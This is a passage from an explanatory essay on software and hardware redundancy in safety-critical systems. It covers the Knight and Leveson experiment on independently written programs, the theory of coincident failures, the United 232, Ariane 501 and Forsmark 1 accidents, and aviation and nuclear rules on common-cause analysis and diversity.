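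Majority voting still helped. Knight and Leveson calculated how often every possible trio of versions would have failed under a majority vote. The average trio failed at a rate of about 0.00004, against 0.0007 for the average single version, so voting cut failures by a factor of nearly 20. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001, so a calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30. Littlewood and colleagues add that the trios varied widely, and that some were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

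### The critics and the reply

The paper annoyed the people who had developed N-version programming. Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised it in print and at conferences for several years. In 1990 Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in a tone unusually bad-tempered for the engineering literature.

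Avizienis complained that the experiment measured only a "casual programming process" and its "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that all the university experiments had used students, and that their students had written better programs. In Kelly's own experiment at UCLA, the average version failed on 27% of inputs and groups of three versions still failed on 20%, although Kelly may have picked difficult inputs on purpose. Experience didn't seem to prevent shared failures either. A participant at Irvine who had worked as a scientific programmer for more than ten years wrote a program that failed on the same inputs as one by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

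Joseph called a 200-case acceptance test completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that such software would need more testing. But they said the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 cases only confirmed that the versions were good enough to study. They also cited an experiment by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing tended to miss the faults that caused correlated failures.

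Critics also complained that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left too little room for diversity. Avizienis and Lyu, at UCLA, had used a 64-page specification for an experiment in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages. Knight and Leveson pointed out that much of the extra length told programmers which algorithms and variables to use, which reduced the room for diversity. The UCLA researchers had already conceded that they overspecified part of the logic.

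Joseph's best objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a trio as failing if two of its versions were wrong, even in different ways, although a voter passes on a wrong answer only if the wrong versions agree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no answer has also failed, and that by Joseph's definition a program that always aborted would be perfectly reliable. They are right about a flight-control computer, but Joseph's point has more force where stopping is safe, as on the Gothenburg railway. The choice of definition makes little difference to this experiment, because a later reanalysis with a separate vote on each of the 241 results gave the same figures.

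The critics mainly claimed that better methods had produced different results. In the six-language experiment, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. But this doesn't show that the versions failed independently, because Knight and Leveson had found that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could still make both fail on the same input. They found no sign that anyone at UCLA had measured how often the versions failed together.

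A larger experiment settled the narrow question. Dave Eckhardt of NASA led a team that included both Knight and Kelly, and Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, studied twenty versions of an aerospace program by sixty programmers from four universities. Independence failed again. According to Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, the average trio failed only four times less often than the average single version. (Knight and Leveson's reply, drawing on an earlier report of the same experiment, gives figures that imply a factor of thirty.)

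But the critics were partly right about method. Lyu later ran a flight-control experiment with tighter rules for handling questions and much heavier testing. Bishop reports that after the first round of acceptance tests, the average trio of versions was about 13 times as reliable as a single version, and after the second round, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. Good practice leaves fewer faults of every kind, including shared ones, but nobody showed that it makes the remaining failures independent.

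Bishop's review also identifies the specification as the most common coupling factor in these experiments. All the teams in an experiment received the same specification, so a vote among their programs can't correct an error in it. In a German experiment with reactor software, specification faults were 12 of the 104 faults the teams found, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote another reactor program, and every fault that remained at the end came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements.

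### Why teams that never talk still fail together

Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs failed together, and that a bad specification was not the cause. A year before their full paper appeared, Eckhardt and another NASA researcher, Larry Lee, had explained why such programs would be expected to fail together even if the teams worked in perfect isolation.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) start from all the programs that people might write to meet a given specification. For each input x, let d(x) be the probability that a program chosen at random from this population gets x wrong. This is the difficulty function, which Eckhardt and Lee called the intensity of coincident errors. If three in ten of these programs would get an input wrong, its difficulty is 0.3.

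Two teams that never communicate are like two independent draws from the population. On a given input x, then, both programs fail with probability d(x) × d(x). To find out how often both fail in actual use, one averages this over the inputs:

P(both fail) = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d)

E means the average over inputs, weighted by how often each arises in use. E[d] is therefore the failure probability of a typical version, and (E[d])² is the probability that two versions fail together if their failures are independent. Var(d), the variance of d, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult. Since some inputs are nearly always harder than others, we should expect programs written by two isolated teams to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

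Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, so that half of all programs get them wrong, and that the other 99% are easy, with a failure chance of 0.0001. The average version then fails with probability

E[d] = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0051

and multiplication predicts that two versions will fail together with probability 0.0051 squared, or 0.000026. The true figure is

E[d²] = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.0001² = 0.0025

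which is about 96 times higher. No programmer in this example has copied from another, read the same textbook or misread the same line. Nearly all the failures simply fall on the hard inputs. When version A fails, the input is hard 98% of the time, so version B has about a 49% chance of failing too.

If one correct version is enough, as when any one of several programs can shut down a reactor, each further version only halves the risk here. It would cut the risk by a factor of about 200 if the versions failed independently. A majority vote among three versions helps even less. On a hard input, each version is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority. Overall, the system fails with probability 0.0050, barely below the 0.0051 for a single version.

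On inputs that more than half of programmers get wrong, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single version. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which reliability peaked at seven versions and fell as more were added. They had no measurements of what fraction of programs fail on each input, so they invented all their cases. In the one they thought most realistic, no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail, and an average version failed 2 times in 10,000. That system needed 17 versions to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, while a calculation that assumed independent failures gave 5.

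In this theory, failures are correlated because some inputs are harder than others, whatever the average difficulty. If every program had a 10% chance of failing on every input, the programs would be very unreliable, but their failures would be independent. Careful development tends to produce programs that are nearly perfect except on one small group of difficult inputs, so they are reliable overall but their failures are correlated.

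Programs can fail on the same inputs even without human misunderstanding. Bishop and a colleague traced some joint failures in the reactor programs to what they called error masking. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any one of several conditions is true. If it evaluates one condition wrongly, nobody will notice while another is true, since the alarm sounds anyway. The mistake shows only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version. If those inputs make up a tenth of the total, and two versions' hidden errors are independent of each other, the versions fail together ten times as often as multiplying their visible failure rates would predict. This is a simple case of Eckhardt and Lee's formula, with the difficulty at zero for nine-tenths of the inputs. Bishop notes that the missile program was full of such either-or logic, so Knight and Leveson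 may have picked something close to a worst case. That is a fair reason not to apply their factor of ten to other software, although NASA's later program had little scope for masking and its versions still failed together.

Eckhardt and Lee's theory is hard to apply in practice, because estimating d(x) for a new project requires commissioning a great many programs and counting how many get x wrong. With human programmers, that is too expensive outside a laboratory. AI coding agents can write versions cheaply, and in 2026 researchers used them to repeat the Knight and Leveson experiment. The theory also concerns averages over all the pairs of programs that teams might have written, so a particular pair can do much better or much worse. It shows why a manager shouldn't multiply the two programs' failure probabilities, but it doesn't provide a number to use instead.

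### Choosing teams with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population of programs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that must use different methods, say different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

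P(both fail) = E[d_A] × E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Two versions would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that 1% of inputs are hard for A and a different 1% are hard for B, with the same failure chances as before. Both versions then fail together about once in a million inputs, which is roughly 26 times less often than independence predicts and 2,500 times less often than two versions with the same weaknesses. But the advantage over independence disappears if more than about 1% of A's hard inputs are also hard for B. If a tenth of them are, the versions fail together nearly ten times as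 often as independence predicts.

Negative dependence does occur. Among the faults in the European reactor programs, Bishop found pairs that, by luck, never caused a joint failure. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so whenever one program was wrong the other was right. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between the difficulty functions of the two universities in the Knight and Leveson data. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way at present to justify a claim of negative correlation for a real system.

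If two methods produce equally reliable versions on average, a pair made with both should fail together no more often than pairs made with one method do on average, even if the covariance is positive. In that sense, Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes the worst case. The condition of equal reliability matters because a manager who picks an unfamiliar method just to be different may get a version so poor that the pair is worse than two made with the better method. The result is for systems that need only one working version. For majority votes among three versions, Littlewood and colleagues say that one can construct examples in which using different methods makes the system less reliable.

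Bishop found that the choice of programming language had little to do with how many faults the versions shared, although using different languages is the easiest kind of diversity to arrange and to show to a regulator. That makes sense if the shared mistakes concern geometry or an unclear specification, since a programmer can forget the 180-degree case in any language.

### Several versions or one good one

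By the 1990s few specialists would defend the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, but buyers still had to decide whether to pay for more than one. Three versions cost up to three times as much to write, and the same budget would pay for a great deal of extra checking of a single version. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777. Littlewood and colleagues report that the company did not want to restrict conversations between its software and system engineers, because they are a good way to catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus used diverse software, but the safety certification of its aircraft did not depend on it.

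Les Hatton, a British software consultant, accepted in *N-version design versus one good version* (1997) that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. He still concluded that using several versions was much more reliable than using the best single program anyone knew how to write, and that the extra versions paid for themselves in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

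The Knight and Leveson figures make this plausible. Their average trio failed nearly 20 times less often than their average program, for about three times the programming. A single team with triple the budget would have to remove about 95% of its program's failures to match that. Testing becomes less productive over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up early and the rest may take a very long time to appear. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the known faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

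Pike (2009) disagrees, arguing in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* that even slightly correlated faults reduce the gain so much that other kinds of fault tolerance are better value. Pike cites a 2001 article by Lui Sha, which concludes that one carefully built version is almost always the better use of a fixed budget. The evidence can't really settle this, because hardly anyone has compared three versions built by separate teams with a single version built by one team for the same total budget. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, say only that diverse software has been more reliable "on average" in the known experiments.

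Hatton's case is strongest for a buyer who can't tell a good program from a bad one in advance. All 27 students' programs passed an acceptance test, and most of the students who estimated their own program's reliability guessed too low. A buyer who commissioned only one of these programs would have had a 6 in 27 chance of getting one that never failed, and a 1 in 27 chance of getting the one that failed 9,656 times. If the buyer had run that program alongside two others, they would have outvoted it on most of the inputs it got wrong.

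## Three accidents with duplicated equipment, 1989 to 2006

In 1989 an airliner lost all three of its hydraulic systems, in 1996 a rocket lost both of its guidance units within a tenth of a second, and in 2006 a reactor lost two of its four emergency power trains. Each time, engineers had duplicated the equipment so that one failure would do no harm. But the hydraulic systems shared a location, the guidance units shared their software, and the power trains shared a type of electrical unit vulnerable to a power surge from the grid.

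### United Airlines flight 232: shared location

The DC-10 has an engine under each wing and a third in the tail. Its pilots move the elevators, ailerons and rudder by hydraulic pressure and have no manual alternative. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) describes how Douglas, the manufacturer, protected that pressure. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems with separate fluid, each driven by a different engine, and could fly on any one of them. If an engine stopped, a motor could pass power from one hydraulic system to another without mixing their fluids. If all the engine-driven pumps stopped, the crew could lower a small generator into the airstream to run an electric pump. These backups replaced lost power but could not help a system that had lost its fluid.

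Douglas had thought about engine debris too. System 1's lines ran down the left side of the fuselage and system 3's down the right. System 2's lines stayed behind the wing, away from the wing engines. In the tail, Douglas limited how far back system 3's lines went, to reduce their exposure to the tail engine. But the elevators and rudder are in the tail, so all three systems had to go there. Each section of elevator also drew on two systems, in case one failed. The right inboard section, for example, used systems 1 and 3. This redundancy brought lines from different systems together within range of debris from the tail engine.

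On July 19, 1989, United flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board when the tail engine's fan disk burst. The disk was a 370-pound titanium wheel that held the large blades at the front of the engine. General Electric had made it in 1971 with a small defect in the metal, and a crack had been growing from that defect since early in the disk's life. United's inspectors had missed the crack when they last examined the disk, 760 flights earlier, when it was about half an inch long. The steel ring around the fan could stop a single loose blade but not a disk.

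Fragments went through the right side of the tailplane and cut the lines of systems 1 and 3. System 2 failed because the break-up of the engine tore away some of its pumps' hoses. The pumps were on the engine, just below the fan. The crew saw all three fluid gauges at zero, and the control surfaces stopped moving about a minute after the burst.

The aircraft had begun a descending turn to the right. The captain, Alfred Haynes, reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings leveled. From then on the crew steered with the two wing engines. More thrust on one side turned the aircraft toward the other, and because the engines hang below the center of gravity, more thrust on both raised the nose. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty DC-10 instructor who had been traveling in first class, worked the throttles, one in each hand.

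Control was very crude. The aircraft kept climbing and sinking in slow waves about a minute long, and a change of thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so the crew couldn't properly correct anything in the last half-minute before landing. They reached a runway at Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the engine failed, flying at 215 knots and descending far too fast. The right wingtip struck first, and the aircraft broke up and burned. The crash killed 112 people, including one who died a month later, and 184 survived. Other DC-10 pilots later tried the same approach in a simulator. The NTSB concluded from their attempts that a safe landing was virtually impossible and that airlines could not train crews to make one.

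The crew had no procedure to follow because Douglas, United and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had all thought a total loss of hydraulics too unlikely to need one. In 1970 the FAA had told Douglas to design the DC-10 to minimize the damage from a burst engine rotor. Douglas replied that the chance of one engine or system harming the others was "extremely remote", and the FAA accepted this 16 days later.

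Before the accident, anyone with the drawings could see that three sets of hydraulic lines ran around one engine. There had also been warnings from other aircraft. In 1971 a Boeing 747 hit a row of approach lights on takeoff and lost three of its four hydraulic systems. In 1981 the fan assembly broke away from the tail engine of a Lockheed L-1011 over New Jersey and disabled three of the plane's four systems. In 1985 a badly repaired bulkhead gave way near the tail of another 747 in Japan, all four systems failed, and more than 500 people died. Although the 747 accidents had nothing to do with titanium disks, an engineer could have learned from them that a single blow could disable several hydraulic systems.

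Douglas's engineers had noticed the problem and moved the lines apart, but they misjudged how far apart they needed to be. The FAA did not publish guidance on how widely engine fragments spread until 1988, and the NTSB thought that even this underestimated what had happened to flight 232. The guidance was based on only a third of a disk hitting the aircraft, and it did not specifically cover large pieces of fan disk.

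The investigators disagreed about how much blame the design deserved. The majority's statement of probable cause began with the crack that United had missed. Jim Burnett, the only dissenter, named the design as a cause too, and called the accident "foreseeable, even though remote". He cited how easily Douglas had found a remedy afterwards, a valve in system 3, just ahead of the tail, that closes when the fluid level drops. If something cuts all three systems in the tail, the valve keeps enough fluid in the rest of system 3 to give the crew limited control.

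I think Burnett has the stronger argument, though only for damage in the tail. The valve works whether a fan disk, a bulkhead or anything else cuts the lines there, so Douglas could have fitted it without predicting any of these causes. But a small leak in system 3 can now make the valve cut off that system's supply to the tail while the other two systems are healthy. The valve also doesn't help if a wing engine does the damage. The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems, and asked for research into backup controls that run on a different source of power.

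### Ariane 5 flight 501: shared software

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996, and the flight lasted about 40 seconds. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket carried two inertial reference units, which use gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out where a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup that the main computer would switch to at once if the active unit failed. The two had identical hardware and software, nearly all of it inherited from Ariane 4.

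Before launch, each unit has to align itself by working out which way is down and which way is north. The calculation works only while the rocket stands still, but on Ariane 5 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Engineers had asked for this extra running time more than ten years earlier, on previous Ariane models, so that a launch team could stop a countdown in its last seconds and restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. A team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the software would match Ariane 4's.

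The alignment routine calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The unit stored this number as a 64-bit floating-point value and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't go above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the launch sequence the number exceeded the limit.

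The failed conversion produced an error, and the specification required a unit to report any error of this kind, save a record of it, and shut down its processor. The backup unit did so first. The active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, and by then the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The Inquiry Board does not explain why the backup shut down first. Both units were running the same code on measurements of the same motion, so they would reach the limit almost together, and a tiny difference in sensors or timing could have decided the order. The order made no difference to the rocket, because if the active unit had stopped first, the backup would have taken over for only about 0.05 seconds.

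The active unit's last output was diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the airflow began to tear it apart, and its self-destruct system fired as designed.

The Inquiry Board traced the rule that a guidance unit should switch itself off in flight to the Ariane program's habit of considering only random hardware failures. If a component in one unit breaks, it makes sense to stop that unit before it sends out bad data and let the other take over, because the same component is very unlikely to break in both units within the same few minutes. But both units had the same software mistake, so the rule shut them both down even though their hardware was working.

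The programmers had looked for errors of this type. They found seven variables that could overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, reasoning that each either had a physical limit or a large margin of safety. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. There is no sign that anybody checked whether it would also be true on Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification.

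The Ariane 5 accident was the easiest of the three to foresee. The inertial units were identical by design, so the project knew they ran the same software. A ground test that fed a unit simulated signals for the planned flight would have exposed the fault. The project had meant to include real units in its full simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models of them instead, partly because it considered the units already proven, although their years of successful flights had been on Ariane 4.

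Different software might not have saved the rocket. A second team might have protected the variable the first left exposed. But both teams would have worked from the same specification, as in the earlier experiments where independently written programs shared faults. This specification left out Ariane 5's flight path and ordered a shutdown after any error. The Ariane 5 program planned simpler remedies. According to the European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), it would switch off the alignment routine after lift-off, stop the units from shutting down their processors when they detected a fault, and review how the rocket handled double failures. Keeping the processors running would help with other software errors too, although data from a faulty program may be wrong.

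### Forsmark 1: shared settings, perhaps

On July 25, 2006, workers were doing maintenance in the 400,000-volt switchyard outside Forsmark 1, a Swedish reactor running at full power. According to the European Nuclear Society, someone opened a disconnector, a type of isolating switch, while it was live, and the resulting arc caused a short circuit. The voltage reaching the plant dropped and then rose too high.

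Forsmark 1 had four emergency power trains, A to D, each sized for half of the emergency load. Each train had a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS. A UPS converts alternating current to direct current to charge a battery, and converts direct current back to alternating current to feed instruments and controls that must not lose power even for a moment. The diesel generators also needed some of that power for their speed controls.

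The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011) describes what followed. The voltage surge knocked out the UPS units in trains A and B. The reactor shut down and all four diesel generators started, but generators A and B did not connect to their trains because they depended on power from the failed UPS units. A separate relay fault blocked the plant's alternative connection to the outside grid. The control room lost many of its readings. Half of the pumps in each safety system were running, which was enough. After 22 minutes, the operators reconnected trains A and B to outside power. It took them 45 minutes to confirm that the reactor was safe and stable.

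The diesels are meant to supply power when the grid fails, but a grid disturbance disabled two of them through their own controls. The plant's safety analysis had covered a loss of outside power together with the loss of one train, but not two. If trains C and D had failed in the same way, the safety pumps would have had no diesel power until the operators restored an outside supply, which they would have had to do with even fewer instruments.

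Nobody seems to have fully explained why C and D survived. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls the event a common-cause failure and notes that the other two trains were unaffected, but gives no reason. AEG, which made the UPS units, wrote a report on the failure. *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006), an expert review from Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology (KTH), found that AEG's report did not fully explain why two of the four units had failed. The European Nuclear Society mentions "inaccurate adjustments in a couple of electrical circuits", which suggests the settings were involved, but it does not say which circuits or how they differed.

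The four trains may not have been quite identical. According to an official event notice reproduced by the Laka Foundation, the plant would change the power supply of the diesels' speed sensors in only two divisions before restarting the reactor. That suggests the generators were wired differently, though it would not explain why two UPS units withstood the surge. All four UPS units may also have been close to their limit, with small differences putting two of them over it. The best description of the coupling factor is therefore a shared type of UPS, connected to a shared grid, with too little tolerance for high voltage. Settings may well explain the low tolerance, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about the DC-10's hydraulic lines or Ariane's code.

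Someone looking for shared features could have found the grid and the UPS type on a wiring diagram. Recognizing the danger would have been harder, because that required knowing how big a surge could reach the units and at what voltage each would trip. Still, anyone could have asked operators about the risk before the event. The Swedish regulator, SKI, did so three days afterward, asking every nuclear operator in the country whether its reactors could withstand a similar disturbance, and some reactors shut down as a result.

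An international group that studied the event found that plants had been replacing motor-generator sets, in which a motor turns a generator, with electronic UPS units that needed less maintenance but were less robust. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, design standards had not kept up with changes like this. Each replacement could look like an improvement while giving all the trains in a plant the same new weakness.

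The regulator set conditions for restarting, which Nord Pool (2006), the Nordic electricity exchange, passed on to its members. The conditions included making the battery-backed network more resistant to high-voltage surges and securing the supply from the diesel generators. Greater surge resistance protects against surges up to the new limit. A separate power source for the diesels' controls would also help if a UPS failed for another reason.

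### Location, software and settings compared

| | Flight 232 | Ariane 501 | Forsmark 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | 3 hydraulic systems | 2 inertial units | 4 power trains |
| Copies lost | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Coupling factor | Location in the tail | Software and shutdown rule | UPS design, perhaps its settings |
| Trigger | Burst fan disk | Faster gain in horizontal speed | Short circuit outside the plant |
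| Where to look for the coupling | Layout drawings | Equipment specification | Wiring diagram and settings of each unit |

A shared location is the easiest of these to find, because it shows on a drawing. Finding shared software takes a little more knowledge, since two boxes that look separate can run the same program. Shared settings are the hardest to find, because settings can differ between units of the same model or match in units from different makers. An inspector has to read them on each unit.

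In the 1989 and 1996 accidents, however, the designers knew about the shared feature but misjudged its risk. Douglas knew that its hydraulic lines passed near an engine but thought fragments were very unlikely to cut every line. The Ariane partners knew that both units ran the same code but thought the number would stay well within its limit. The dangers in all three cases are also easier to recognize now that they have caused accidents. Any large machine has hundreds of shared features, most of which never cause trouble, and a designer can't remove them all. Aviation and nuclear rules now require analyses that search for the dangerous ones.

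The repairs suggest a way to choose among them without predicting the next trigger, which is to consider what would remain if the shared feature failed everywhere at once. Nothing would have remained on the DC-10 until Douglas added a valve, or on Ariane 5 until the units stopped switching themselves off. Extra copies in the same location or with the same software would not have helped in either case. At Forsmark, a fifth train might or might not have survived, and we can't tell which without knowing why C and D survived.

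## Rules that require separation and diversity, and their critics

The FAA accepted Douglas's assurance that one engine was extremely unlikely to harm other parts of the DC-10. But since the 1990s, regulators have generally expected a documented search for shared causes, and nuclear regulators often also expect a second system that works differently.

### Three searches of an aircraft

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards, which the FAA revised in 2024, requires that any failure condition that could destroy an airliner be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. Regulators take "extremely improbable" to mean about once in a billion flight hours, or less. Manufacturers can show that a failure condition is this unlikely only by multiplying the probabilities of individual failures, so they have to argue that those failures are independent. Their usual guide is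 ARP4761, a recommended practice that SAE International published in 1996 and revised in December 2023, which describes three common-cause analyses.

In a zonal analysis, engineers go through the aircraft one compartment at a time, first on drawings and then on the aircraft itself, looking for neighboring parts that could damage each other. They might find a hydraulic pipe that could leak onto an electrical connector below it, a problem that a diagram of either system alone would not show.

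In a particular-risks analysis, analysts start from an event, such as a burst tire, a bird strike or a burst engine rotor, and trace everything it could reach. On the DC-10, they would have traced fragments of the tail engine's fan disk towards the hydraulic lines, though the result would have depended on how far they expected the fragments to spread.

In a common-mode analysis, analysts check each place where an engineer has multiplied the probabilities of two failures, and look for reasons the two might happen together, such as shared software, a bad batch of parts or one careless mechanic. In 1983 mechanics left the rubber oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011. The crew shut down one engine over the sea near Miami as its oil ran out, and then the other two stopped. They restarted the first just in time to land. US rules for twin-engine jets on long ocean routes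 now limit when one mechanic can do the same job on both engines.

### A checklist that produces a beta factor

The IEC 61508 standard for safety electronics covers equipment such as emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants. A single plant has too few failures to measure its own beta factor, the fraction of failures that affect every redundant copy at once. The standard therefore supplies a questionnaire, with questions such as whether the cables for each channel run separately and whether different people maintain the channels at different times. Good answers earn points, and more points mean a lower beta. Before an adjustment for the number of channels, beta ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

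*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an older scoring table that informed the standard. An analyst grades a system from A (poor) to E (ideal) in eight categories, including separation, staff training and testing. Each grade earns a set number of points, and beta is the total divided by 51,000. Straight As give a beta of 0.3, straight Cs about 0.017 and straight Es 0.001.

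The points fall by a factor of about four with each full grade, so one bad grade can outweigh seven good ones. A system with an A for the way people interact with it and an E for everything else scores 3,041 points, which gives a beta of 0.06. That seems sensible, because careless maintenance can disable well-separated channels. A rival method multiplies 19 partial scores instead of adding them. Shorthill and colleagues point out that under this method, 18 scores of 0.99, nearly the worst possible, and one good score of 0.1 produce a beta of only 0.083.

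Both methods turn expert opinion into a number. Reliability engineers chose the weights in the table, and its inventor set the limits to match values in the literature. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, argues that the IEC checklist often overestimates beta, which leads companies to buy unnecessary safety features that make their systems more complex. The checklist's questions also reflect the technology in use when experts wrote them. Govardhan Rao compared the checklist, which concentrates on design, with historical railway safety data and found that operational problems were the main contributors to common-cause failures. A railway could presumably improve its score by changing its hardware without fixing those operational problems.

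### Software in reactor protection systems

US reactor rules have mentioned common causes since 1971. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guide for staff who review digital systems, quotes the original instruction to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements". Another 1971 criterion calls for diversity "to the extent practical", so the amount required was open to negotiation.

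Computers made the negotiation over these rules harder. In *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, Wyman and Johnson call common-mode failures a "fact-of-life" in older systems too, but note that these hardware failures are often spread out in time. The wrong grease may stop one pump in March and the next in May, which gives somebody a chance to notice the problem. Identical programs that receive the same bad input fail together, as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 did.

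In July 1993 the NRC's commissioners adopted a four-point policy. An applicant proposing a digital protection system had to assess the whole plant's defense in depth and diversity. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the applicant then had to work out what would happen if the digital system suffered a common-mode failure. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means, unlikely to fail from the same cause, of performing that function or an adequate substitute. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that did not depend on the digital system.

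Under the policy, the analyst assumes that the software has failed and looks at what is left, so no one needs to know how it would fail, or how often. In exchange, the NRC lets applicants use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones, because it treats such failures as less likely than those a plant must be designed for. The backup also need not meet the full standards for safety equipment, provided that it is good enough to work when needed.

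Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 report for the NRC usually known as NUREG/CR-6303, set out how to do the analysis. It distinguishes six kinds of diversity:

| Kind | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The technical approach | Analog circuits alongside a computer |
| Equipment | The make or model | Processors from two manufacturers |
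| Functional | The physical action | Inserting control rods or injecting boron |
| Human | The people | Separate teams of designers and testers |
| Signal | The quantity measured | Pressure or neutron levels |
| Software | The program | Two programs with different algorithms |

Knight and Leveson tested human and software diversity with 27 programs written by students, which still failed together far too often. Signal diversity looks more promising because two programs that read different instruments don't receive the same difficult inputs, but it won't help if both designers have misunderstood the accident.

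The NRC's guide warns that diversity without independence may achieve nothing. Two different programs that share a power supply, memory or a communications module can still fail together. So can two systems that technicians set up with the same faulty maintenance tool.

An applicant can avoid the need for a backup by testing the system completely, which the guide defines as covering every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. A device that reads just three 16-bit numbers has about 280 trillion combinations of inputs. Testing them all at a million per second would take nearly nine years, not counting the tests of input sequences.

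### The policy change of 2022 to 2023

In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to relax the 1993 policy. Dorman argued that methods for designing digital systems and calculating plant risk had matured. The policy required a diverse backup wherever a software failure could disable a safety function, even if the effect on overall risk was tiny. Dorman's staff wanted to accept other defenses, or no automatic backup, where an applicant could show that this was safe enough.

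The staff still did not trust anyone's estimate of how often such software fails. For the most important systems, they would not accept a calculation as evidence that a design technique had made a common-cause failure less likely. They instead proposed a bounding calculation, in which the analyst puts a deliberately high failure probability into the plant's risk model and checks how much the risk of a core melt rises. If it hardly rises, the failure doesn't need a diverse backup.

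The commissioners approved the change in May 2023 and went further than their staff had asked. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had wanted risk calculations to count under the fourth point too. The staff had refused because without separate displays and controls, operators could not run the critical safety functions by hand if the digital system failed. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* includes a sentence the commissioners added that lets an applicant propose an alternative if the plant design has "a commensurate level of safety". A risk-significant failure still requires a diverse backup unless the applicant shows that other measures are adequate.

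The NRC is now trying to speed up digital upgrades. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) describes a draft from November 2026 that would remove wording that seemed to bar plants from replacing their reactor protection systems without the agency's prior approval. The NRC considers the old wording misleading. The draft also refers plants to a qualitative method for judging software common-cause failures. Under the 2024 guide, that method alone is enough only for less important systems, so the draft's effect may depend largely on how plants and inspectors read the two documents together.

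### Sizewell B's two protection systems

Sizewell B, on the east coast of England, opened in 1995 with two different systems for shutting down its reactor. In June 1989 Malcolm Bruce, a member of Parliament, had asked the government whether it was wise for reactors to depend solely on computers for safety. According to Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, the minister Michael Spicer replied that Sizewell B would have a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers.

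The primary system came from the American company Westinghouse. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* describes its four parallel channels, or guardlines, whose outputs go to a vote. The secondary system used a type of magnetic logic already familiar in British reactors. A later ministerial answer, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, calls it "established United Kingdom technology". The answer also says that nuclear inspectors would not let the operator load fuel until they had assessed the safety case, the structured argument that the plant was safe enough.

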